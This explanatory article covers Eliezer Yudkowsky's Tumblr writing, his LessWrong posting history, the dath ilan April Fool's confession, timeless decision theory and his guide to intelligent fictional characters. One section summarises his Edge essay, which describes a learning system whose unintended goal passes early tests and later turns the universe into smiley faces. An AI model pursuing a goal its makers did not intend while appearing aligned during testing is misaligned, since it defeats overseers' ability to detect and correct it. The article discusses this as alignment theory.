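# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Tumblr: its posts on fiction, rationality and AI

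## Yudkowsky's writing outlets and what the Tumblr held

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist and fiction writer, kept a personal blog on Tumblr in the mid-2010s, alongside half a dozen other outlets. Its two best-documented works are an April Fool's "confession", which introduced a fictional parallel Earth called dath ilan, and a guide to writing intelligent characters, finished in December 2014. Both date from a period of nearly three years in which he published no new posts on LessWrong, the group blog where he had become known.

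Yudkowsky was born on September 11, 1979, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and has long been a research fellow there. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to July 2000; LessWrong's page on Yudkowsky gives 2001. Much of his work starts from the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that an AI able to improve itself would quickly far exceed human intelligence. Such an AI could shape the future around whatever goals it had, so his papers, from *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 to *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* in 2011, repeatedly address how people could give it good ones. He has written fiction throughout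 his career, including the very long serial *Planecrash*. In September 2025, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

### From a mailing list to Harry Potter

Yudkowsky's main worry was AI, but he spent most of a decade writing about human reasoning. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* explains why. Around 2001 he ran a mailing list called SL4, where he grew frustrated with people who could not think in ways he considered obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and failed. He then withdrew to work on AI directly but made less progress than he wanted. He decided to teach rationality first, until there was a culture that could keep producing AI safety researchers while he returned to research.

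Yudkowsky's teaching began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson had just started. LessWrong Wiki's *All Articles* lists "The Martial Art of Rationality" and "A Fable of Science and Politics" among the 2006 titles. Yudkowsky posted daily for long periods, and these essays became known as the Sequences. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) recounts that they later became the book *Rationality: A-Z*. The blog also carried his writing on AI and his fiction. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson argued there at length over the intelligence explosion, and MIRI later turned the exchange into an ebook. *Three Worlds Collide*, a story of first contact with two alien species, ran in eight parts between January 30 and February 6, 2009.

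LessWrong opened later that February with Yudkowsky's existing posts, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. The new site had threaded comments and voting, and members could write their own posts from March 5. On March 19, Yudkowsky posted "Rationalist Fiction". The title is the term for stories whose characters solve problems by reasoning that a reader could follow and reuse.

The best-known example, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), began a year later. The serial retells J. K. Rowling's story with a hero brought up on science, and it ran on a fan fiction archive from February 28, 2010, to March 14, 2015. It attracted readers who would never have started with an essay on probability, and it also brought in some money. According to Rice's timeline, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of the organization,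 and four named HPMOR.

### How far Yudkowsky left LessWrong

The usual account is that Yudkowsky largely left LessWrong after 2013. A list of dated posts that riceissa published as *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong* allows a check. Its yearly totals are these:

| Year | Posts | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 146 | 59 fall in January and February, most of them written for Overcoming Bias |
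| 2010 | 17 | 12 predate HPMOR's first chapter |
| 2011 | 12 | HPMOR continues |
| 2012 | 29 | 20 fall between October and December |
| 2013 | 21 | The last is from September 16 |
| 2014 | 0 | The Tumblr guide reaches its end in December |
| 2015 | 0 | HPMOR ends in March |
| 2016 | 2 | The first is from July 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | The book *Inadequate Equilibria* also runs on the site from October |
| 2018 | 10 | The list stops on December 12 |

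"Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation" went up on September 16, 2013, and no other post followed it for more than two and a half years, so the usual account is right about the date for posts.

The larger drop, though, had come in early 2010, almost exactly when HPMOR began. In the ten months after that first chapter, Yudkowsky posted five times. Only one post, "Undiscriminating Skepticism", looks like an essay; the rest are two event notices, a job advertisement and a request for interesting facts. A partial revival ended in 2013. It had included a run of posts on truth, causality and the foundations of mathematics in autumn 2012, then technical work on self-modifying AI and a report titled *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in the first half of 2013.

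Yudkowsky returned to LessWrong in the autumn of 2017 with "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" and two essays on the mindset of computer security. riceissa's list omits the chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria*, which would raise that year's totals, and it also omits comments. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, which is hostile to much of the site, acknowledges that he still commented there occasionally.

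The reason he stopped is less certain than the date. According to RationalWiki, the site was no longer fun for him, but the article cites no source for this. According to the EA Forum, he switched his main effort to fan fiction around 2013, but the dates don't fit this well. HPMOR had by then been running for three years, and he had posted more on LessWrong in 2012 and 2013 than in either of the two years before. Yudkowsky gave his own reasons for moving to Facebook in a comment that people on LessWrong later linked to when they argued about the move. Users there remembered him explaining that the site kept pulling him into arguments with people who wanted to score points, whereas on Facebook he could block anyone tiresome. A later request is consistent with what they remembered. When a new team rebuilt LessWrong in 2017, he asked for the power to delete comments without leaving a trace.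 The developer who led the work later confirmed the request, adding that he had wanted the feature for other reasons too.

### The scattering of LessWrong's writers

Many others left in the same years. Scott Alexander, probably the site's most popular essayist after Yudkowsky, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. The LessWrong Wiki's history attributes part of the exodus to the community's success, since enough members lived in the San Francisco Bay Area to meet in person, and MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to do research instead of recruiting. It also says that prominent writers wanted to develop their own voices without having to ask whether a subject was within the site's bounds.

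By December 2015 LessWrong was so quiet that a long post, *LessWrong 2.0*, proposed either repairing the site or closing it to new contributions. The post quotes a user who had found only seven people with more than 100 points of karma, the site's measure of votes received, over the previous month. It also quotes Alexander, who wrote on his own Tumblr that it was by now "pretty much diaspora all the way down". The post explains the decline much as the wiki does, but adds that by 2012 there may have been little left to say about rationality.

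LessWrong's *Rationalist movement* page instead gives the departure of Yudkowsky and other leading writers as the main trigger. It dates the wind-down to 2014, while Bloom puts the steady decline in 2015 and 2016. Both accounts can be true if the writers left first and the readers left later. But so many authors left for similar reasons at about the same time that it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to Yudkowsky in particular.

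Tumblr was one of the main places they went. The wiki kept a list of LessWrong users there, and RationalWiki cites a "Rationalist Masterlist" that a Tumblr user compiled in June 2015. Critics used Tumblr too. According to Rice's timeline, su3su2u1, a writer known for attacking both MIRI and HPMOR, admitted in February 2016 to using several other pseudonyms and lying about personal details under them, and soon deleted the account.

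Yudkowsky wrote on several sites at once and used them for somewhat different purposes. He posted his current thoughts and held conversations on Facebook, though LessWrong users complained that the discussions there were hard to find again later. He was using Reddit even before the break. His LessWrong posts linked to a discussion on Reddit's HPMOR forum in August 2012 and to an official "uncensored thread" on Reddit in February 2013. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, he published reference articles on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He took up Twitter later and eventually spent more time there than on Facebook.

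### What went on the Tumblr

LessWrong's page on Yudkowsky briefly describes each of his outlets, and labels the Tumblr "fiction / on writing". That may surprise readers who know him from elsewhere and expect the Tumblr to cover both human rationality and AI, the two subjects for which his personal website calls him "a man who wears more than one hat".

The label needs some caution because the page is a brief overview that describes recent habits as much as old ones. It uses the name "Twitter/X", so someone revised it in 2023 or later, and it describes the Facebook account as mostly reposts, which is very different from what LessWrong users described in the 2010s. For the Tumblr, however, the label fits the two well-documented works. The guide is advice to writers, and the confession is fiction, though it also makes claims about AI. LessWrong's example of what else was there, "Masculine Mongoose",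 is a short story.

The Tumblr did cover rationality through writing advice, since a guide to intelligent characters has to include something about how intelligent people think. Yudkowsky had discussed a related subject on LessWrong in "How to Write Deep Characters" on June 16, 2013, and eighteen months later this sort of advice was appearing on Tumblr. In that respect, the blog took over a kind of writing he had once published on LessWrong, where *Three Worlds Collide* had also appeared.

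The blog's first and last posts are unknown. The earliest post with a firm date is the confession, from April 1, 2014, and the next firm date is the guide's completion that December. In December 2015, a commenter on *LessWrong 2.0* wished for a single page listing everyone's posts, whether by Alexander on his blog, someone else on Facebook or Yudkowsky on Tumblr. So at least one former regular still thought of Tumblr as the typical place to find him. All three dates fall inside the gap on LessWrong.

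Yudkowsky may well have written short essays or replies about rationality or AI on Tumblr, since users can repost one another's entries with a reply attached, and the rationalists there often argued. No such post seems to survive in a dated quotation or copy, so the case for calling the blog a venue for discussing AI risk has to rest on the confession.

### Where the AI argument appeared

When Yudkowsky argued about AI at any length in those years, he did so elsewhere. One example is *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), his answer to the online magazine Edge's question to contributors that year, "What do you think about machines that think?" It is under a thousand words long and contains no story.

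The essay begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks because that was where the money was. By the same logic, Yudkowsky focuses on smarter-than-human AI because most of the value at stake in the future depends on it. He adds that he is not predicting it will arrive soon. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says nobody would ignore a radio message from aliens saying they would land in sixty years. The central difficulty is building a superintelligence that wants good outcomes, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called value loading. This matters because a sufficiently powerful agent will probably get what it wants.

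Could such a mind not work out good goals for itself? Yudkowsky's reply rests on David Hume's observation of 1739 that statements about what is the case do not by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. In modern terms, an agent has a probability distribution, which holds its beliefs, and a utility function, which ranks outcomes, and the second contains information that the first does not. He asks the reader to compare two futures:

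- (a) a galaxy-spanning civilization of diverse and mostly happy minds
- (b) most available matter turned into paperclips

A mind that prefers (a) to (b) must contain some step that introduces that preference. One can then describe a second mind that is identical up to that step but prefers (b) to (a). If the first mind is appalled by the paperclips, one can likewise describe a mind in which whatever causes that reaction is reversed. Greater intelligence improves a mind's beliefs and planning but doesn't change its preferences.

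This shows only that a brilliant agent with terrible goals is possible. The essay then uses a story about training to argue that such an agent is likely. Engineers show a learning system pictures of happy, smiling people, labeled as valuable. While the system is weak, it makes people smile, and the method appears to work. Once it is smart enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it covers the universe in microscopic smiley faces. The system is pursuing the goal its makers programmed, but that goal was not the one they intended. Early tests didn't reveal the difference because both goals produced the same behavior while the system was weak.

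The argument depends mostly on that last point, which is also the easiest to dispute. A critic can accept everything the essay takes from Hume and still expect errors of this kind to show up while a system is weak enough to correct. In 2015, Yudkowsky thought existing algorithms were not smart enough to exhibit most of the difficulties he foresaw, so nobody could test a proposed solution, and the first attempt at something smarter than people might have to succeed. He mentioned the research priorities of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, as one step toward an answer, but wrote that there were no complete solutions on offer "even in principle".

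## The April Fool's confession and its claims about AI

The year before that essay, Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan, an imagined civilization far better placed to deal with such machines, in a Tumblr post titled "My April Fools Day Confession". A LessWrong reader later copied out the two paragraphs that contain the post's argument about AI, and several wikis summarize the premise.

The confession's date comes from *Progress Report, Apr 2014*, in which Yudkowsky (2014) told readers of HPMOR on April 1 that he had published "The Confession of Eliezer Yudkowsky" that day. The title differs slightly from the one on Tumblr, but this is probably the same post. He added that, because it was April Fool's Day, "nothing in it is true", and repeated those words.

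### An ordinary person from another Earth

The narrator is an average inhabitant of dath ilan who found himself in Yudkowsky's body, with both his own memories and Yudkowsky's. According to *Dath Ilan*, a LessWrong wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ravid, the joke is that none of the ideas that made Yudkowsky known were original, because the narrator had picked them up from an ordinary dath ilan education.

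This sounds modest, but it also implies that an unremarkable person from a well-run society would pass for a genius on Earth. One reader objected in an undated comment on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, describing Yudkowsky as "claiming he's a god" from a different world. The narrator actually claims to be ordinary by his own world's standards, though the comparison is unflattering to people on Earth.

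Dath ilan differs from Earth in how well its people coordinate. Many problems on Earth, such as overfishing, persist because everyone would gain if all changed their behavior together, but nobody gains by changing alone. According to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, people in the original setting had solved all such problems and learned decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose, in school. The narrator also mentions a class of leaders he calls "the serious people" and the "shadarak", apparently people with advanced training in reasoning. People there praised adapting quickly to a bad situation as a virtue. Alignment Forum's *dath ilan* describes its technology as equal to Earth's or slightly behind.

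The wiki pages list other details, including a land value tax, movable homes and an average IQ of 143. Most are undated, and Yudkowsky later revised the setting heavily, so they are poor evidence of what he wrote in 2014. According to both Glowfic Wiki and the LessWrong page, the idea that the society has hidden its whole history from itself came later.

### What the narrator infers about AI

The narrator turns to AI to explain what he has been doing since he arrived. He recalls that people in dath ilan did not talk about existential risk, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. Nobody discussed nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. He is certain that the serious people had enough imagination to think of all three, so he finds the silence "conspicuous in retrospect". He infers that they and the shadarak had decided the problem would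 not improve "if everyone was talking about it".

He has two further clues. Computing technology had stalled about ten years before he left, and he now feels reasonably sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had thought it wise. The decision theory of self-modifying agents, an abstract subject, also received a surprising amount of publicity. He concludes that AI developers were secretly relying on this theory and that the leaders wanted as many people as possible to check it for mistakes.

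The narrator woke up on Earth with memories of dath ilan. He guessed that if his arrival had any purpose, it was to handle the intelligence explosion, so he hasn't tried to import the rest of dath ilan's civilization. Support for the work came so slowly that he first had to start Earth down a "200-year road" toward something called the "de'a'na est shadarak". In this part of the story, Yudkowsky is describing his own turn from AI research to teaching rationality.

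### Timeless decision theory

The narrator says he knows about timeless decision theory from the publicity in dath ilan. The theory is real, and Yudkowsky devised it. It is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

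| Player's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A player who takes only the opaque box finds the million 99% of the time, for an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both gets the visible $1,000 for certain but finds the million only when the predictor is wrong, for an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

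Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, nevertheless recommends taking both boxes, because only the effects of an action count and the action can't change what is already in the box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Defenders of this answer accept that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the predictor has set out to reward people for choosing badly.

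Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper for MIRI, treats the player's decision as the answer to a calculation that runs twice, once in the predictor's model and once in the player's head. To be so accurate, the predictor must have worked through something close to the player's own reasoning. The player therefore chooses the answer that would be best if both calculations produced it, which is to take one box, for an average of $990,000. This doesn't require the choice to affect the earlier prediction, since two calculators given the same sum will agree without either affecting the other.

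Evidential decision theory, a rival, also recommends taking one box, but on the grounds that this is good news about what the box contains. The difference shows when a choice is only a symptom of something. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a throat disease, and the gum is harmless. A simple evidential theory recommends against chewing, since chewing is a sign of the gene. Timeless decision theory allows it, because the gene isn't running a copy of anyone's reasoning.

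The idea also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the players are copies of the same program, however, they will make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both betray. A passage quoted on Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* credits Yudkowsky with the claim that agents who know each other's source code should cooperate even when they play only once.

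The theory gives no exact rule for when two processes count as the same calculation, which is a serious gap because most real cases fall somewhere between perfect copies and unrelated processes. It also requires an agent to work out what would follow if a calculation produced a different answer from the one it actually produces, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory general method for doing this.

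### Agents that rewrite themselves

Newcomb's problem also illustrates the other subject that dath ilan publicized, reflective consistency. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. Causal decision theory fails this test. Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that the predictor will inspect its program on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. Changing the program on Monday can still affect what goes into the opaque box, so by its own theory the agent should rewrite itself to take one box on Wednesday. This raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000.

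This has little practical importance for a human player, since people can't edit their reasoning at will. But a program that can edit its own code might make the switch, and its designers would then have studied a theory the program no longer used.

Even an agent with a theory worth keeping has a problem when it builds a successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that an action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will find plans the first agent never thought of. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Because the two share their axioms, the first agent must guarantee the same of its own proofs.

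The obstacle is a 1955 result by the logician Martin Löb. In any reasonably strong system of axioms, a proof of "if P is provable here, then P is true" can be turned into a proof of P. An agent that established the guarantee for every possible action could therefore prove that every possible action was safe, including disastrous ones. The agent could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms, which it could vouch for without contradiction. But that successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

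Work on tiling agents looks for a way around this. The name comes from the hope that an agent could approve a successor of the same design, which could then approve another, like identical tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky had published on these questions before the joke. The list of LessWrong posts that riceissa compiled includes "Reflection in Probabilistic Logic", from March 24, 2013, which explored whether a system could describe its own beliefs consistently if it used probabilities and accepted a tiny margin of error. In the confession, the narrator says he is reconstructing tiling agents from "much dimmer recollections" than timeless decision theory, a joke that reflects how much less finished the work on tiling agents was.

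Yudkowsky was also busy with this kind of theory that month. In his progress report, he wrote that MIRI had just hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as its second and third full-time researchers, and that he expected to spend most of April with them. On April 12, according to GreaterWrong's archive, Soares posted "Botworld", a simulated world for studying self-modifying agents that are part of their own environment. In dath ilan, by contrast, a whole society had been examining such theory.

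### Does the silence point to secrecy?

The narrator's argument depends on his grounds for thinking the silence would be unlikely unless someone had decided to keep quiet. He rules out one alternative, that nobody had thought of the dangers, but his reason concerns only the leaders. The leaders could have thought of AI and dismissed it as remote. People could also have avoided such subjects out of taste or habit.

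His position in society is a bigger problem. By his own account he is average, and average people don't hear most of what specialists discuss. This point came up on LessWrong years later, after Yudkowsky had returned to dath ilan in a question-and-answer post. One reader doubted that an open society with a free market could secretly hold back computing, because the company with the fastest machines would put the others out of business, and an agreement among everyone to prevent that would be hard to hide. Another replied that the average person on Earth never hears of plenty of world-shaking ideas either, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of breeding for traits over several generations in a laboratory. The reply makes the silence more believable, but it weakens the narrator's inference, because if ordinary people miss such ideas anyway, his hearing nothing is poor evidence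 of a policy.

The stalled computers are weaker evidence of a hidden AI project than they seem. If chips had stopped improving because of cost or a physical limit, fewer people would have had reason to think about machine intelligence, which would explain part of the silence. The popularity of decision theory doesn't require a hidden project either, since a society that prides itself on coordination has an obvious reason to teach children why agents who reason alike should cooperate. The exercise about an agent that can modify itself is more specific and harder to explain by an interest in coordination, though philosophers might use it simply because it exposes flaws in a theory.

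The narrator's best evidence is that the silence covered three technologies. Slow computers might explain why people did not worry about AI, but not why they did not worry about an engineered virus. A shared policy explains all three silences more simply than three separate accidents would. But he noticed the pattern only after reaching Earth and learning to care about these dangers, and someone who already has a theory can easily find clues for it in old memories.

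Under the supposed plan, public reviewers could find errors in a proof, but they would have more trouble judging whether its assumptions fit a real machine if they didn't know that one was going to be built. And the more people study agents that rewrite themselves, the more of them will guess why the subject matters. *dark ilan*, a later piece of fan fiction by Brennan, is about someone who does. Vellam, a quality control inspector for cheese, works out the truth about artificial general intelligence and keeps it to himself for two years. He finally reports it because he would rather be isolated than spend another day on cheese, and he goes to live in the secret AI laboratory. Such a secret might hold this way, but only if its keepers found or heard from nearly everyone who guessed.

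### What Yudkowsky meant seriously

The confession refers to real research and to things Yudkowsky had done, so "Nothing in it is true" can't be taken literally. He did think the intelligence explosion was the most important problem to work on, and that self-modifying AI needed a theory that would survive the modification. He was also frustrated that so few people supported this. The body swap and the other Earth are invented. Judging by what he published at the time, so are the halt in computing and the leaders' secret decision.

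In 2014 Yudkowsky wanted more people to examine the theory, as dath ilan's leaders supposedly did, but he told them what it was for. In the same progress report he planned to write up MIRI's existing results as tutorials "for bringing in other minds" and to finish a series on open problems in friendly AI, his term for AI with goals that are good for people. The following year he explained the danger to a general audience at Edge. This shows that he wasn't recommending secrecy for MIRI, which still had to find people and money, but not that he thought secrecy would be wrong for a society with more capable institutions.

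The joke let Yudkowsky describe a better-run world without having to show how anyone could build it, and raise the possibility that public discussion of AI might do harm without having to defend that idea. Other writers in his circle have used the date similarly. Scott Alexander published a speculative essay about cooperation between possible worlds on an April 1, and Issawiki describes this as creating "plausible deniability", then treats everything in the essay as serious. Readers who disagree with such a post have nothing definite to argue with. In the comments on GreaterWrong, someone complained that Yudkowsky's many stories were confusing because they came across as research. Another reader answered that people could just read his nonfiction, and that a logician had written *Alice in Wonderland*. That answer works for the decision theory, which has papers behind it, but not for the claim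 about secrecy, because the evidence for it is a society Yudkowsky invented, where he decided what people would discuss.

Reactions dated to 2014 are hard to find. According to GreaterWrong's archive, none of the fifty highest-scoring LessWrong posts from that April has a title about the confession. Several concern AI risk, including one that linked to a public warning about superintelligent machines from Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists. This doesn't show a lack of interest in the confession, since it was posted on Tumblr and its first readers would most naturally have answered it there.

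## The guide to writing intelligent characters

By the end of 2014, Yudkowsky had also published a manual for fiction writers on the Tumblr. On December 30, katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, told LessWrong users that he had "recently finished" the series. He gave this advice after almost five years of writing HPMOR, which was then less than three months from its end. It is unclear when he began the series.

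Quotations identify two of the guide's parts by title, but the full order of the parts is unknown. "Intelligent Characters" came first in the series and set out level 1, the lowest of three levels of intelligent character. "True Moral Conflicts" was a separate page beneath it. *writing advice*, a personal collection of tips, mostly direct quotes, includes long passages from both. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), a post on the blog First Church of Space Jesus, paraphrases five of the guide's rules and then criticizes the project behind them. Yudkowsky's wording for level 1 is therefore well documented, while levels 2 and 3 are known mainly from that paraphrase and from his earlier writing.

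### Three levels of intelligence

A level 1 intelligent character has an "inner spark of life and optimization", where optimizing means looking for better ways to get what one wants. These characters keep "trying in routine ways to optimize their own life" with reasonable self-awareness, but they needn't do anything brilliant. Yudkowsky considered this the minimum for a believable character and wanted everyone in a story to meet it, so even a guard with two lines of dialogue should prefer not to be stabbed.

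Level 2 characters are cleverer than that, so the writer has to put more effort into planning what they think and do. *On rationalist fiction* explains that this effort replaces the usual shortcut of using technobabble or a bow tie to mark someone as a genius.

Level 3 is the least well documented. It appears to add thinking that readers can learn from and use outside the story. Yudkowsky stated this aim for the genre in 2009, and the blog post criticizes it by objecting to holding up characters' internal monologues as models of rational thought.

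Yudkowsky gives several methods for reaching level 1. The simplest is for writers to imagine being the character and ask what they would do after becoming a vampire, or if a vampire and a werewolf were both in love with them. An answer that no story has used before may be the start of a plot.

Another method is to model a character's thinking on someone the writer respects. Yudkowsky based the cynicism of Professor Quirrell, a character in HPMOR, on two friends, Robin Hanson and Michael Vassar. He thinks both are persuasive even when they are wrong, so he found himself giving Quirrell good arguments for conclusions that Yudkowsky himself rejected. The model can also be fictional, such as Miles Vorkosigan, the hero of Lois McMaster Bujold's science fiction novels. Readers will notice borrowed catchphrases, but few will notice the source if the writer has really imagined the model's inner life.

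### The rules and the reasons for them

Yudkowsky warns that Level 1 characters will take any chance to "toss your precious plot out the window", because plots tend to need someone to walk into danger and sensible people prefer to avoid it. He recommends changing the circumstances rather than the character, so that the sensible response is also the one the story needs. Characters can still make mistakes, but they should be intelligent mistakes, ideally ones that the reader also misses the first time.

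The blogger also likes this rule because supporting characters are the first to act out of character when a plot needs someone to, and in popular fiction they are often the characters who aren't white men. For example, a woman introduced as a formidable fighter gets kidnapped without explanation because the hero needs someone to rescue.

A writer should also introduce the tools for solving a problem, and the rules of the setting, before they matter to the plot. A hero who escapes with a spell that nobody has mentioned hasn't outwitted anyone, because the author supplied the answer. If the spell appeared three chapters earlier, the hero had to think of using it, and the reader could have thought of it too. Yudkowsky applies this to disasters as well. A force that the reader has never heard of shouldn't turn up at a dramatic moment and kill half the cast, though the characters may know nothing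 about it.

A character can show intelligence by making good use of tools the reader already knows are available. Jargon and odd clothes only show that the author wants the character to seem clever. A good idea is more convincing, but the author has to come up with it.

A story should spell out a main character's reasoning whenever an important decision depends on it. The reader can then check the argument, and so can the author, who will find it harder to defend a decision that merely suits the plot after writing out the steps. Yudkowsky would extend this to antagonists and supporting characters, since writing out an opponent's reasoning quickly shows whether the opponent has a real case.

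Yudkowsky wants stories to set good against good, so opponents need a real case. In "True Moral Conflicts", he describes a true ideal as one worth pursuing even though some of its supporters are corrupt and its policies have downsides. A true moral conflict sets two such ideals against each other, balanced so that the author doesn't know which side is right. A single ideal also works if it contains a moral question that the author can't answer. Yudkowsky adds that writers must let themselves feel an ideal's appeal and talk about it in public, or their readers won't feel it either. Setting good against good also makes intelligent characters easier to write, because an author has trouble explaining why a clever person would be on a side that is plainly wrong.

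### One scene at each level

Suppose Ines, an innkeeper, receives a letter in her brother's handwriting. It asks her to bring forty silver coins to the old mill at midnight, alone. The letter is a forgery, robbers are waiting, and the author needs her at the mill for the next chapter.

In a version below level 1, she simply goes. She is worried about her brother, but she really goes because the author has planned an ambush.

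A level 1 Ines doesn't want to be robbed. She would send someone to her brother's house, leave the silver at home and take the cook along, which would ruin the ambush. So the author changes the circumstances. Her brother is traveling, she can reach him only through the boy who brought the letter, and the letter says creditors will seize his house at dawn. Now the trip is a reasonable risk. Trusting the handwriting is a mistake, but most readers will have made it too.

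At level 2, Ines sends the boy back to ask whether her brother still has the gray horse he rode to their father's funeral. An earlier chapter mentioned that the two of them walked to the funeral through snow. When the reply comes that the horse is well, she goes to the mill with the constable and six of his men. The author still gets the scene there, and nobody has to call Ines brilliant because an attentive reader could have spotted the trap in her question.

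A level 3 version also follows her thoughts as she writes the note. The letter sounds like her brother, but she realizes that a forger who had studied his letters would sound like him too. She needs a question that the two would answer differently. Her mother's name won't work, because half the village knows it. A false memory is better, since her brother would probably correct it and a forger would have no reason to.

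Some invented numbers show how much better the horse test is than looking for familiar phrases. Suppose Ines starts out thinking the letter is equally likely to be genuine or forged. If her brother's favorite phrases appear in 90% of his letters and 80% of good forgeries, finding one makes the odds only 9 to 8 that the letter is genuine. If he would let the imaginary horse pass 10% of the time and a forger would do so 95% of the time, a reply that lets it pass makes the odds 95 to 10, or nearly ten to one, in favor of forgery. This is Bayes' theorem, which Yudkowsky had failed to get across on his mailing list. A reader who has never seen the formula could still use Ines's method on a suspicious email.

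### The complaint about Sherlock Holmes

Yudkowsky set out the idea behind level 3 almost a year before HPMOR began, in his LessWrong post *Rationalist Fiction*. He wrote that mystery stories are full of people who claim to use logic, but that a reader can't go home and do what Sherlock Holmes does. He called Holmes a "mutant superhero" who finds the right clues as if by magic and whose long deductions always come out correct.

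His counterexample was *The World of Null-A*, a science fiction novel by A. E. van Vogt. Its hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, has studied General Semantics, a real system of thought devised by Alfred Korzybski, who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory". Yudkowsky conceded that van Vogt had many flaws as a writer, and he declined to discuss the premise that General Semantics turns people into superheroes. But he thought the book met a high standard:

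- Gosseyn learned his techniques, and other people in his society use them too.
- Van Vogt tells the reader what some of the principles are.
- The reader follows Gosseyn as he applies them, for instance when he notices that two different things share a name.

Yudkowsky could remember only one other example in science fiction and fantasy, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*. He thought such books were rare because an author has to know an interesting technique before a character can use one. Van Vogt could draw on Korzybski, and Stiegler could draw on Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

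One commenter defended Holmes by noting that in a typical story he first makes a small deduction about a client and explains it, which gives the reader a pattern for solving the main mystery from clues in the text. This is a fair answer to the charge that Holmes has no method, although the method works so reliably only because Arthur Conan Doyle decided what the clues would mean. Another commenter challenged Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true, pointing out that what remains is often less likely than a mistake in the elimination.

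The standard proved hard to apply. One commenter urged everyone to read R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* trilogy, whose hero trains in reasoning at a monastery, and said the books gave him a strong sense of "I could do that" until he tried. He conceded that the hero comes from a centuries-long breeding program, and another reader objected that the hero reads minds from facial muscles and catches arrows in flight.

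Yudkowsky is kinder to Sherlock in the guide, where he names the BBC's version of the detective, alongside Vorkosigan, as a mind that a writer might respect enough to borrow. This is consistent with his earlier complaint, because a level 1 character needs an inner life but doesn't have to teach the reader anything, so Sherlock can succeed at level 1 and still fail at level 3.

### Four objections

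*On rationalist fiction* praises the guide's rules and recommends them to writers with no interest in LessWrong. Its four objections are mostly to what Yudkowsky and his followers hoped to do with the rules.

The blogger argues that people don't always behave rationally, and that thinking clearly requires enough time, energy and food and not too much stress. Acting with foresight under worse conditions is a rare skill that takes practice. An occasional thoughtless decision also keeps a story from becoming a predictable game in which each side always makes its best move.

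Level 1, as Yudkowsky defines it, requires only routine efforts and allows mistakes, so characters don't have to be constantly rational. But he wants those mistakes to be intelligent, and an exhausted person often makes a stupid one that any reader would spot, so the objection partly holds. The blogger's own solution, showing the exhaustion or bad temper before the plot depends on it, seems right. Some of the genre's readers want predictability. LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist fiction* describes protagonists who think so clearly that a sufficiently astute reader can predict them.

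The blogger also thinks it presumptuous to offer a character's internal monologue as a model of rational thought, and that these passages are better seen as exercises in critical thinking and rhetoric that may teach the author as much as the reader. This is the most serious of the objections, because it applies directly to level 3. An author controls the outcome as well as the reasoning, so even a bad method can succeed throughout a story. The story can show what using a method feels like, but its happy ending isn't evidence that the method works. Yudkowsky knew of this problem. LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* lists his October 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". His best defense is that a reader can test a technique outside the story. For example, the distinction between a map and a territory is useful whether or not it gives anyone extraordinary abilities.

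The blogger and Yudkowsky nearly agree about teaching science in fiction. The blogger considers it "kind of stupid", because a lesson tends to seem out of place and the author then has to explain why a character knows the subject and can teach it. The warning about teaching skill is useful. By the blogger's own account, Yudkowsky advises against teaching science in fiction unless the plot justifies it. The blogger is stricter and would avoid it unless there is no alternative.

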